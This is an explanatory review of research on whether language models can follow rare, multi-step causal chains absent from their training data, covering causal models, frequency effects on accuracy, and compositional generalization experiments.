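# Can Language Models Reason About Rare, Multi-Step Causal Chains Absent From Their Training Data?

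## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often ask them about causes, like why a fever came back, what a new tax will do to rents, or which of last week's changes broke a website. Some of these questions have well-known answers that many people have written down. Others concern a chain of events that nobody has described before, in which each event causes the next, or removes an obstacle to it, over many steps. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether language models can follow such a chain or can only repeat causal knowledge from their training text.

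The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In 2022 researchers noticed that models gave better answers to simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. The text a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write long chains of thought by default. Most of that further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model, usually for a correct final answer. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* The date matters because several of the best-known negative results come from models older than o1.

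### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that language models only match patterns from their training text and therefore cannot follow a causal chain that is new to them. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) came close to saying this in *Causal Parrots*, where they wrote that language models "cannot be causal" and that a model that answers a causal question correctly is reciting.

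In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) expressed the same idea as two levels of causal reasoning. Level 1 retrieves causal knowledge that the model has stored or that the prompt supplies, while level 2 works out new causal knowledge. They argued that current models manage only level 1, partly because a model predicts each word from the words before it, and the order in which a sentence mentions events often differs from their causal order. They conceded that a model may still get the causal order right if it was trained on the same content in many phrasings.

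Chi and colleagues also tested four models on questions they wrote from news published after 1 January 2024, later than the models' training data. All four scored lower on these questions than on older benchmarks, and the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, stayed under 70% on the hard version. These results support the strong claim less than they appear to. The test contains no causal chains, because Chi and colleagues deliberately excluded intermediate causes and every question involves a single cause and a single effect. The hard version also adds misleading false causes, which could lower scores even on familiar news.

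The weak form of the claim is that accuracy falls as chains become rarer, longer or more nested. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of this kind on a maths word problem, where errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for every model tested except o1.

One clean success on a new chain would refute the strong form, though much depends on what counts as clean. No number of successes would refute the weak form. Assessing it requires a series of problems that differ in only one respect, and a rough estimate of how steeply accuracy should fall anyway, since a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long chain for any reasoner.

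The phrase "only match patterns" is also a problem, because critics usually infer pattern matching from uneven performance, and people perform unevenly too. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for instance, cites Lake and Baroni's finding that neural networks learned their training examples without acquiring rules that carry over to new combinations, and a later finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 language models to complete short everyday scenes. Both people and models correctly answer that soup on a stove grows warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but they often still choose "warmer" when the soup is on the table. The human participants averaged 71%, below DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%). If errors like these proved that a system cannot reason, they would also prove that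 people cannot. The part of the strong claim that can still be tested is its prediction that models fail when the causal chain is new.

### Causal models and Pearl's three levels

To test that prediction, researchers need problems with a definite right answer, and they mostly get them from a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Its simplest part is the causal graph, a diagram with variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable that fixes its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. One rule is Flame = Gas level × Igniter, where Igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. Another is Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on. The graph has arrows into Flame from Gas level and Igniter, but it does not show that the rule multiplies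 them.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas. In the model, this replaces the rule for Flame with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged. A counterfactual, such as "had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare", is evaluated the same way, by starting from what actually happened, making the change, and recomputing the result.

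Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate them with medical cases:

- **Association:** what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
- **Intervention:** if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- **Counterfactual:** was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

They also proved that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the higher levels. For example, records of who took aspirin and who felt better are not enough to determine what aspirin does, because people who take it may differ from those who don't. Some knowledge of the causal structure has to come from outside those data.

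### An example with invented words

Suppose a reader learns that zorbin raises flen, flen switches off the dral, the dral blocks tover when it runs, and tover cracks the ulm. Today zorbin was present, and the ulm cracked. Would the ulm have cracked without zorbin?

Let each variable be 1 or 0, with Z for zorbin, F for high flen, D for a running dral, T for tover and U for a cracked ulm. One natural reading gives three rules:

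- F = Z
- D = 1 − F
- U = T × (1 − D)

When zorbin and tover are both present, flen is high, the dral is off and the ulm cracks. If we intervene to set zorbin (Z) to 0, flen stays low and the dral runs, so tover cannot get through. The ulm then does not crack (U = 0), so the answer is no.

That "no" follows only if nothing else can switch off the dral or crack the ulm, a condition the story leaves out. The ulm would crack without zorbin if the dral had a hand switch that somebody had already turned off, if there were a second source of flen, or if frost could crack an ulm and the night were cold. A test has to rule out such alternatives explicitly or accept "it depends" as a correct reply. Zečević and colleagues had this problem with a standard causal graph about burglaries and earthquakes, in which two neighbours may telephone. GPT-4's responses included the objection that it had no information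 about who these people were, and the researchers left out its scores for that graph because they saw no fair way to mark such answers.

Backup causes complicate matters further. Suppose an attendant switches off the dral by hand only on days when there is no zorbin. Today there was zorbin, so it stopped the dral and the attendant did nothing. Without zorbin, the attendant would have stepped in and the ulm would still have cracked. Philosophers call this preemption, and most of them would still count zorbin as a cause of today's crack. One analysis in the encyclopedia's entry on causal models gets this result by keeping the attendant idle, as actually happened, and removing only the zorbin, in which case the ulm survives. Establishing that the ulm would have cracked anyway therefore does not settle whether zorbin caused the crack.

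A correct "no" can also be a lucky guess, since "no" is the usual answer when a story runs from a cause to an effect and the cause is then removed. A matched story with the opposite answer helps rule this out. Changing one word, so that flen switches the dral on where it would otherwise be off, means that zorbin now protects the ulm. The correct answer becomes "yes", because the ulm would have cracked without zorbin. A model that tracks only which words occur together has no basis for treating the two stories differently. Guessing the usual answer can otherwise score well. On one of the test sets in *Causal Parrots*, a model that always said "yes" would have scored 75%.

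### Three meanings of "multi-level"

People who call a causal chain "multi-level" or "nested" can mean quite different things. The simplest meaning is length, the number of links from first cause to last effect. Even length depends partly on how the chain is described. If a description adds the chemical process by which zorbin raises flen, the chain gains a link, though nothing in the world has changed.

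They may instead mean that one cause acts on another causal link. The dral controls whether tover can crack the ulm, but does not itself crack or mend it. In the rule U = T × (1 − D), tover alone determines U when D is 0 and has no effect when D is 1. Flen turns the dral off, which lets tover take effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) discusses this arrangement as double prevention, where one event prevents something that would have prevented the effect. In its example, James Bond shoots down a missile that would have stopped a villain's cyber attack, and so unintentionally becomes a cause of the attack.

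Some philosophers deny that this is causation, since nothing passes from Bond to the attack. Others answer that many ordinary cases of causation work the same way on close inspection. Releasing the catch on a catapult, for example, only removes what was holding the arm back. Structural causal models count such cases as causation, because in them a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, and so does an answer key built from such a model.

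The remaining meaning is a counterfactual inside a counterfactual. Suppose there had been no zorbin; if someone had then switched off the dral by hand, would the ulm have cracked? Here the interventions come one after the other, and the answer is yes. A harder variety mixes two imagined situations. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, take the case of exercise, which lowers the risk of heart disease partly by improving cholesterol. To find out how much exercise helps by other routes, one asks what would happen if a person's exercise changed while their cholesterol stayed at the level it would have had without the change. In symbols, the quantity is

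E[Y(x′, M(x))] − E[Y(x)]

where x and x′ are two amounts of exercise, M(x) is the cholesterol level that goes with x, and Y is heart disease. For the ulm, the matching question is what happens if zorbin is absent but the dral stays in the state that zorbin would have put it in. The dral is off, the ulm cracks as before, and the difference is zero. All of zorbin's influence runs through the dral.

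These three kinds of difficulty can vary independently. A chain of twenty links may contain no blocker, and a nested counterfactual may involve only three variables. A model's score on long chains is therefore weak evidence of whether it can handle double prevention, and tests of nested counterfactuals need to be considered separately.

### Four kinds of novelty

"Absent from the training data" is just as loose. The zorbin story could be new to a model in at least four ways.

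| What is new | What the training text contained | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Many stories in which something disables a guard and damage follows | The same story told with zorbin, flen, dral, tover and ulm |
| Combination | Each link separately, in different documents | A question that needs all the links at once |
| Length | Chains of up to four links | A chain of twelve |
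| Structure | Only chains in which each thing brings about the next | A chain with a blocker that something else removes |

Invented words alone are the mildest form of novelty. A model trained on many stories about failed alarms and jammed safety valves already has the pattern and only needs to fit new labels to it. The strong claim is interesting only if it concerns the other rows. Within the second row, stating the links in the prompt is very different from requiring the model to recall them from training. If the model must recall them, a wrong answer may come from failing to recall one link, which shows nothing about whether the model can join them.

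Published tests often change several of these at once or don't make clear which one they changed. For instance, Chi and colleagues' news questions had new events but the simplest possible structure, so low scores on them are not evidence about how models handle longer chains.

### How can anyone know that a chain is absent?

Outsiders mostly can't verify that something is absent from the training data of the most capable models. Chi and colleagues observe that developers rarely disclose this data, and that using articles published after a model was trained guarantees only that the model hasn't seen them word for word. Its training data may well include an older report of a similar event. They added a statistical check that uses a model's word probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The check indicated that their articles were less familiar to the models than older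 benchmarks were, which is useful evidence but not proof. Test questions, or others from the same source, can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. An early version of the *Causal Parrots* experiments was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4, and the researchers had sent their questions through OpenAI's interface, under terms that let the company use them. They could not establish whether GPT-4 had been trained on either.

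Researchers have several ways around the problem, but each has drawbacks. Using invented words guarantees only that the names are new. Computer-generated problems go further, because a program can generate a random causal graph, attach rules and compute the answer. Maasch and colleagues released code that produces such tasks with adjustable complexity. Each problem is almost certainly new as a whole, but a model may have trained on others from the same template. Generated benchmarks also have other flaws.

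Researchers can also study models whose training text is open to inspection. Meta's OPT learned partly from the Pile, a public collection that includes over six gigabytes of Wikipedia. Researchers can search such a collection for a fact, or count how often it occurs, instead of guessing. They can't do this for the most capable commercial models, whose training text isn't public.

Training a small model from scratch on artificial data gives the tightest control, because the experimenter knows every example and can withhold exactly one kind of chain. However, the results may not carry over beyond this setting. Discussing one experiment in which a model transformed short strings of letters, the blogger Sean Goedecke objected that this was computation, not reasoning. He argued that reasoning requires choosing between options and noticing a wrong track, and probably requires human language. His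 objection weakens broad conclusions about reasoning models more than it weakens a narrow finding about which kinds of novelty a particular network fails on after particular training.

### The "causal parrots" dispute

Zečević and colleagues start from the result that, in Pearl's hierarchy, observational data alone generally cannot answer questions about interventions. If so, no amount of training text should enable a model to answer them, yet models did answer some. The researchers' explanation was that text, unlike most data, contains other people's causal conclusions. For example, a statistician could infer from thousands of measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a model can learn the sentence stating this from Wikipedia without the measurements.

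They turned this into the conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They admitted that the parts about training data were "fiendishly difficult" to check, so they tested only the models' answers.

Not all of the results supported the paper's claim. On twenty questions of the type "if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with up to ten variables, OPT answered 20% correctly, GPT-3 45%, and Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50%. GPT-4 answered all twenty correctly, though it may have seen the questions before. GPT-3 also answered all twenty correctly when the prompt included worked examples. In a smaller set on two-link chains, six questions used the made-up words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all six correctly, and GPT-3 none. GPT-4's only two mistakes in that set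 were on questions with real-world terms, where outside knowledge could interfere.

Six short questions are not much evidence, but the results count against the conjecture, since no document had stated what a Quab causes. A defender could reply that the training text contained the general rule that causes of causes are causes. But a model that applies a general rule to unfamiliar things is doing more than reciting facts, and the strong claim would then no longer predict failure on causal chains absent from the training data.

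Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) took the other side, reporting that language models did well on several causal tasks. One task used a collection of 108 pairs of variables and asked which variable in each pair causes the other. Zečević and colleagues did not contest the scores, but replied that the models had seen only the variables' names, not the measurements, so a high score showed knowledge of what people already believe about altitude or temperature. They added that the collection's creators do not guarantee its answers. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, took a position between the two. They argued that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like several experts combined, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. On this reading, the two camps disagreed less about what models could do than about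 whether to call it causal reasoning.

All of that concerned models from 2023 or earlier and is now out of date, but the argument over mechanism continues. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) still holds that the statistics of cause and effect in training text are often enough to mimic human causal reasoning. In the Quanta Magazine essay, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes reasoning models as doing "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He does not deny that it works, and he spoke admiringly of the OpenAI model that in May 2026 solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that this model reasons as a human would, and that an earlier critical study by Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in models that are now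 obsolete.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought, and reading them might not help decide between these possibilities. Kambhampati's laboratory found in 2025 that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when the researchers replaced its correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones.

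## How much does accuracy depend on frequency in the training data?

If the weak form of the claim is true, models should do worse on causal chains that are rarer in their training text. Whole chains are hard to count because the same chain can be worded in many ways. Researchers have instead counted words, facts and types of task, and compared accuracy on common and rare ones.

A chain can be rare in one of these respects and common in another. Suppose a strike at a glove factory delays the cleaning of a telescope mirror, dust builds up, and astronomers miss a comet. The words are all common, but the facts are rare, since hardly any document connects glove factories with telescope mirrors. Explaining why something went wrong is a very common type of task, and the procedure of working back from each event to its cause is also very common.

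A question can be rare in the training data even when the facts behind it are common. Many documents connect smoking to lung damage, and lung damage to breathlessness, but few discuss what would follow if smoking prevented lung damage.

### Rare numbers and rare facts

The first careful counts used models whose training text was public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic problems such as 23 × 18 to GPT-J, a small model trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and calculated a performance gap:

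Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication problems correctly, and the gap between the most common and the rarest numbers was 77.6 percentage points. Its accuracy on the rarest numbers therefore can't have been above 22.4%. For addition, overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. For converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training data, so they were rare only relative to the others.

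Razeghi and colleagues proposed that a gap of zero may be necessary for saying that a model reasons. But they made no causal claim and acknowledged that other variables might explain the correlation. Difficulty is an obvious candidate, because common numbers tend to be small or round and so easier to multiply. Accuracy on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points. Size can't explain that difference, but factors might, since 24 has many small ones and 23 is prime.

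Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, went further by changing the training data. They first counted how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around ten thousand. They then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents before the removal, which is good evidence that the documents themselves caused the higher accuracy.

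They also checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people did best on those questions. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and the models did not, so this comparison rules out difficulty in reading the text more than difficulty in remembering the facts. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence that accuracy depends on frequency.

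For causal chains, the result matters most when the model has to recall the links from memory. If a chain has three links and the model recalls each independently 55% of the time, it recalls all three about 17% of the time. At 25% per link, it recalls all three less than 2% of the time. Being better at joining the links it remembers doesn't raise these rates.

Larger models remember more rare facts, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that failures on rare knowledge persist despite scaling. Rarity also affects simple inferences. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) describes 108,000 statements built from logical rules, on which GPT-4 was 21% worse at spotting false statements when they were unusual. A statement counted as unusual if a language model gave it a low probability, which is only indirect evidence of how often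 people have written it.

Rare words do not always lower accuracy. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) compared three early models on ten grammatical tasks. The frequency of a noun explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance, even though some nouns were over ten thousand times as common as others. Nearly all nouns follow the same grammatical rules, so a model that has learned a rule from common nouns needs only a few examples of a rare one. If following a causal chain is a general skill of this kind, unfamiliar names should lower accuracy only slightly.

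### Rare versions of familiar tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifting by 13, an old internet convention for hiding spoilers, is over 100 times as common in online text as shifting by 12, but the two are equally simple to decode. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, first released in 2023, McCoy, Yao and colleagues used pairs like this to separate how common a task is from how complex it is. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better on common tasks and on answers that are likely as text, even when likelihood has no bearing on which answer is correct.

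Researchers tested five models on eleven tasks and found that accuracy depended on both how likely the correct output was and how common the task was. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher, it got 51% right if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely one. When it reversed a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare variant.

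McCoy and colleagues stated explicitly that these results show some things are harder for language models, not impossible. Most of their tests used plain prompts that did not ask the model to write out its steps, and they noted that writing out steps can raise accuracy substantially. In the preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they called it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode ciphers at all.

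*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on eleven familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was adding numbers in base nine, where 27 + 62 = 100. Another was judging chess openings on a board where knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. Simpler questions checked whether a model had understood the new rule. Models usually scored above chance under the altered rules, but consistently lower than under the normal ones. They also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Their overall drop in accuracy was smaller than the almost complete failure expected from a model that only recited answers, but larger than the very small loss expected from one that had fully separated the method from its usual setting.

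All of these models came before reasoning models. The same group later repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). On the original task pairs, the difference in accuracy between common and rare versions almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

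The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made some of them harder. In one new test, o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was. It decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. On some rare tasks where its accuracy did not fall, it wrote a much longer chain of thought.

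McCoy and colleagues suggested that this may happen because the model drifts towards likely text as it writes each step, or because it is more likely to produce lines of reasoning that lead to likely-sounding answers. Either could affect a causal chain with a surprising ending, because a model could follow several links correctly and then write the usual outcome.

### How models come to rely on frequency, and stop

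Most of these studies tested models after training had finished. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks models during training, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but the training text mentions France about three times as often, so a model that picks the name that appears more often gets the answer wrong.

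At each stage of training, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict which country the language model would choose, using how often each name had appeared so far, which name came first in the question, and the countries' true sizes. To see how much the language model's behaviour depended on each factor, they removed the factors one at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

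When worked comparisons made up 0.1% of the training data, small models trained from scratch went through three phases. They first chose the more frequent name, then chose by position in the question, and finally chose the correct answer. With 1%, they skipped the second phase. With 0.01% or none, they never reached the third.

Chan and colleagues also changed the training text so that it mentioned every country about equally often. The first phase became much weaker, and models learned the correct method sooner. This is direct evidence that uneven frequencies cause the habit, at least in small models. The researchers acknowledge that selecting text to even out the counts also changes its subject matter, which could confound the result.

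Larger models trained on ordinary text followed a similar course. The researchers examined versions of OLMo-2, an open family of models, saved at different points in training. On country size, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) never learned the task. The 13-billion-parameter model learned it after reading about a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The small models trained from scratch still showed some preference for the frequent name late in training, even after they had begun to use the correct method. A finished model that shows a frequency effect may therefore also be using the correct method.

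Larger models may also do better on rare tasks because they forget less between examples during training. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a study in which small models briefly learned a rare task, then lost most of it while training on common ones. Larger models kept more of what they had learned until the next example arrived. When the researchers kept the number of examples fixed but spaced them further apart, narrow networks forgot more between them, an effect that a raw count of examples would miss.

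Two other papers from 2026 looked at vocabulary. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, studied how pretraining affects performance through the popularity of the words in test questions, and found that the two are correlated. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested a similar relationship by training models from scratch on different collections of text. They measured the mismatch between a collection and a test as

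UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share in the training text. The sum runs over all the words in the test. The score is high when the test often uses words that are rare in the training text.

On each of the ten tests Kim and colleagues examined, collections with a lower score produced more accurate models. Selecting documents whose vocabulary resembled that of a group of tests also raised accuracy on that group, generally by two to four percentage points, with little consistent change on other tests. Kim and colleagues point out that the tests took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, which itself favours familiar wording. The collections' scores also did not predict which ones would produce better results in grammar or arithmetic. The study did not establish whether the effect persists after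 the later training that turns such models into chatbots.

### When a common association overrides the prompt

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances. But the car has to be there to be washed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a frequent association overriding a condition in the prompt.

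Their theory divides a model's response into two steps. The model first picks out a cue in the prompt, which they call a key, and then decides what kind of problem it is facing, which they call a task. For a key k and a task t, they define frequencies in the training text:

- π(k) = occurrences of k ÷ occurrences of all keys
- π(t | k) = occurrences of t together with k ÷ occurrences of all tasks together with k
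- π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k)

Under their assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly

[π(wrong key, wrong task) ÷ π(right key, right task)] × [C(wrong) ÷ C(right)]

where C is the probability that each combination of key and task gives to its own answer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the training text contains "50 metres away" 900 times and "car wash" 100 times, and no other keys matter. In 90% of the passages that mention the distance, the problem is how to travel, so that combination's frequency is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In 60% of the passages that mention a car wash, the problem is how to get a car clean, so that combination's frequency is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If confidence in the answer is the same for both combinations, the odds favour walking by 0.81 ÷ 0.06, or 13.5 to 1.

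The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt favours neither key. If the wording made the car wash 20 times as relevant, the odds would become 13.5 ÷ 20, or about 0.7 to 1, which favours driving. Hu and colleagues accept this and say that the bias can disappear when a model has seen both cues together and learned which one matters. The theory therefore explains how frequency could cause such mistakes but doesn't show that a model must make them.

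On 500 questions about everyday choices, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without its reasoning mode. Other questions paired two similar scientists and gave a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. When the prompt gave only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When it included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

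Many of the mistakes were not due to missing knowledge. With little thinking time, Claude had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts for 61% of the questions it got wrong. More thinking reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. It made little difference to GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse, but Gemini's scores may not be comparable because it helped write the questions.

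The evidence that frequency causes these errors is weaker. Hu and colleagues could not see the models' training text, so they measured fame from Wikipedia pages. Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which rules out a simple preference for famous names. The researchers suggest that the errors come from more specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution or award, but they did not count those.

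On this theory, a completely unfamiliar chain may be easier than one that resembles a familiar story. If the model has learned no competing association, it is more likely to use the information in the prompt. This would fit GPT-4's perfect score on the invented-word questions in *Causal Parrots* and the higher accuracy with invented words on CausalityCheck, a test of causal reasoning.

### Learning a method from other examples

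A frequency count doesn't reveal which documents a model actually draws on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out by estimating how much individual training documents contributed to particular answers. The direct way would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the two, but repeating this for millions of documents would cost far too much. They used an approximation called an influence function, which in simplified form is

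influence ≈ aᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d is the direction the model's parameters would move to make the document more likely, and a is the direction that would make the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the model's current parameters, and adjusts for some parameters being easier to move than others. A high score means giving the document more weight in training would probably have made the answer more likely.

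The researchers calculated these scores for five million pretraining documents and two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions drew on different documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, for example in a formula or code.

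This suggests that the lack of any document containing the glove factory story's whole chain may matter little. Accident reports, detective stories and debugging guides all show how to trace an event back through its causes, and a model could apply the same method to new events. It would be a bigger problem if the method itself were rare in the training data. For example, questions that hold one variable at the value it would have had in a different imagined situation, like the one about exercise and cholesterol, probably appear mostly in technical writing.

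This evidence is limited because influence functions are approximate, five million documents are a small part of a pretraining collection, and the reasoning tasks were short mathematical problems rather than causal stories. The results also don't contradict the earlier studies of frequency, because a model can learn a general method for arithmetic and still make more mistakes with unusual numbers.

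Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, and for some of them replaced a fifth of the general text with questions and answers that showed reasoning. The model given the largest and most varied set of these examples gained 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. Models pretrained without such examples did not catch up when they received more of them later. The examples may have resembled the test questions in content as well as method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning a procedure. It also doesn't establish how much of this training a model needs before it can combine known facts in new ways, a question Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*.

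### Does a frequency effect mean that a model cannot reason?

People who can reason still do worse on rare problems than on common ones. Someone who understands place value, for example, will probably make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten. So a model's lower accuracy on rare problems does not show that it cannot reason. It is more useful to ask whether the model has a method that still works on unfamiliar material, even if less reliably.

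Difficulty also complicates the inference, more so for causal chains than for ciphers, because chains that few people have described are likely to involve specialised subjects, more steps or poorly understood mechanisms. People would find many of them harder too. A fair comparison would use the same causal graph and rules in a common setting and a rare one, state every link in the prompt, and check that the rare version introduces no new ambiguities. The cipher experiments come close to this for decoding, but none of the studies that counted frequencies did it for long causal chains.

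A large drop in the final score can come from a small drop in the reliability of each step. For example, o1 scored 92% on likely messages and 47% on unlikely ones. If each message had 60 letters and errors struck letters independently, o1 would be decoding about 99.9% of letters correctly in likely messages and 98.7% in unlikely ones. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors probably cluster within words. Still, a system with no method for decoding would hardly ever get an entire unlikely sentence right.

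GPT-J, by contrast, was so much less accurate at multiplying rare numbers than common ones that it probably had no dependable method for multiplying. The smaller OLMo-2 models likewise never learned to compare the sizes of countries. Both look like real failures to learn a skill, but the larger OLMo-2 models did learn to compare country sizes from the same kind of text. A particular model may therefore be unable to reason through a particular task without this being true of language models in general.

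## When can a model combine known steps in a new way?

Even when no document describes a causal chain, many may describe its individual links. To follow such a chain, a model has to combine links it learned separately, an ability researchers call compositional generalization. They usually study it with artificial data so they can be sure a test combination is new.

### Early experiments with simple commands

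The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others had argued since the 1980s that neural networks only form associations, and so cannot recombine what they know as systematically as people do. For example, a person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks can do the same. Their test, SCAN, consists of 20,910 simple commands that a network must translate into actions, such as "jump left", which becomes a left turn followed by a jump.

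They used recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining ones right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. But most of these test commands were just new pairs of familiar phrases.

The networks did much worse when the gap between training and test was systematic. When training included only commands that need up to 22 actions, the best network correctly carried out 20.8% of those that need more. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself also failed at commands such as "jump twice", even though their training included "walk twice" and "run twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, reports 12.5% accuracy on a test of this kind.

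Parts of SCAN are still hard for language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to imitate correct answers. The models scored 78% and 69% on new combinations with "turn left", but only 18% and 12% on commands longer than any in training. The models seem to have produced the actions without first writing out how the command breaks down, so a reasoning model might do much better.

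### Joining two facts without writing anything down

In other experiments, researchers teach a network single facts and then test it on conclusions that need two of them. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, give the example of "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", which together give the year Barack's wife was born. Each step is called a hop, so this conclusion takes two hops. The network had to answer without writing "Michelle" in between, which is called implicit reasoning.

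Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. They built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated 20 facts about each entity, or 40,000 in total, and included all of them.
2. They set aside 5% of the facts. The network learned these singly but never saw a two-hop conclusion that used them.
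3. From the other 95%, they derived two-hop conclusions. They put about 270,000 of these in the training data and kept others back for testing.

After 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly. Its accuracy was at most 9.2% on new pairs of facts, even though each fact had appeared in other pairs during training, so it had mostly memorised its answers. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same data, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these new pairs was close to 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The network never improved on pairs of facts it had seen only individually, even after 2 million steps.

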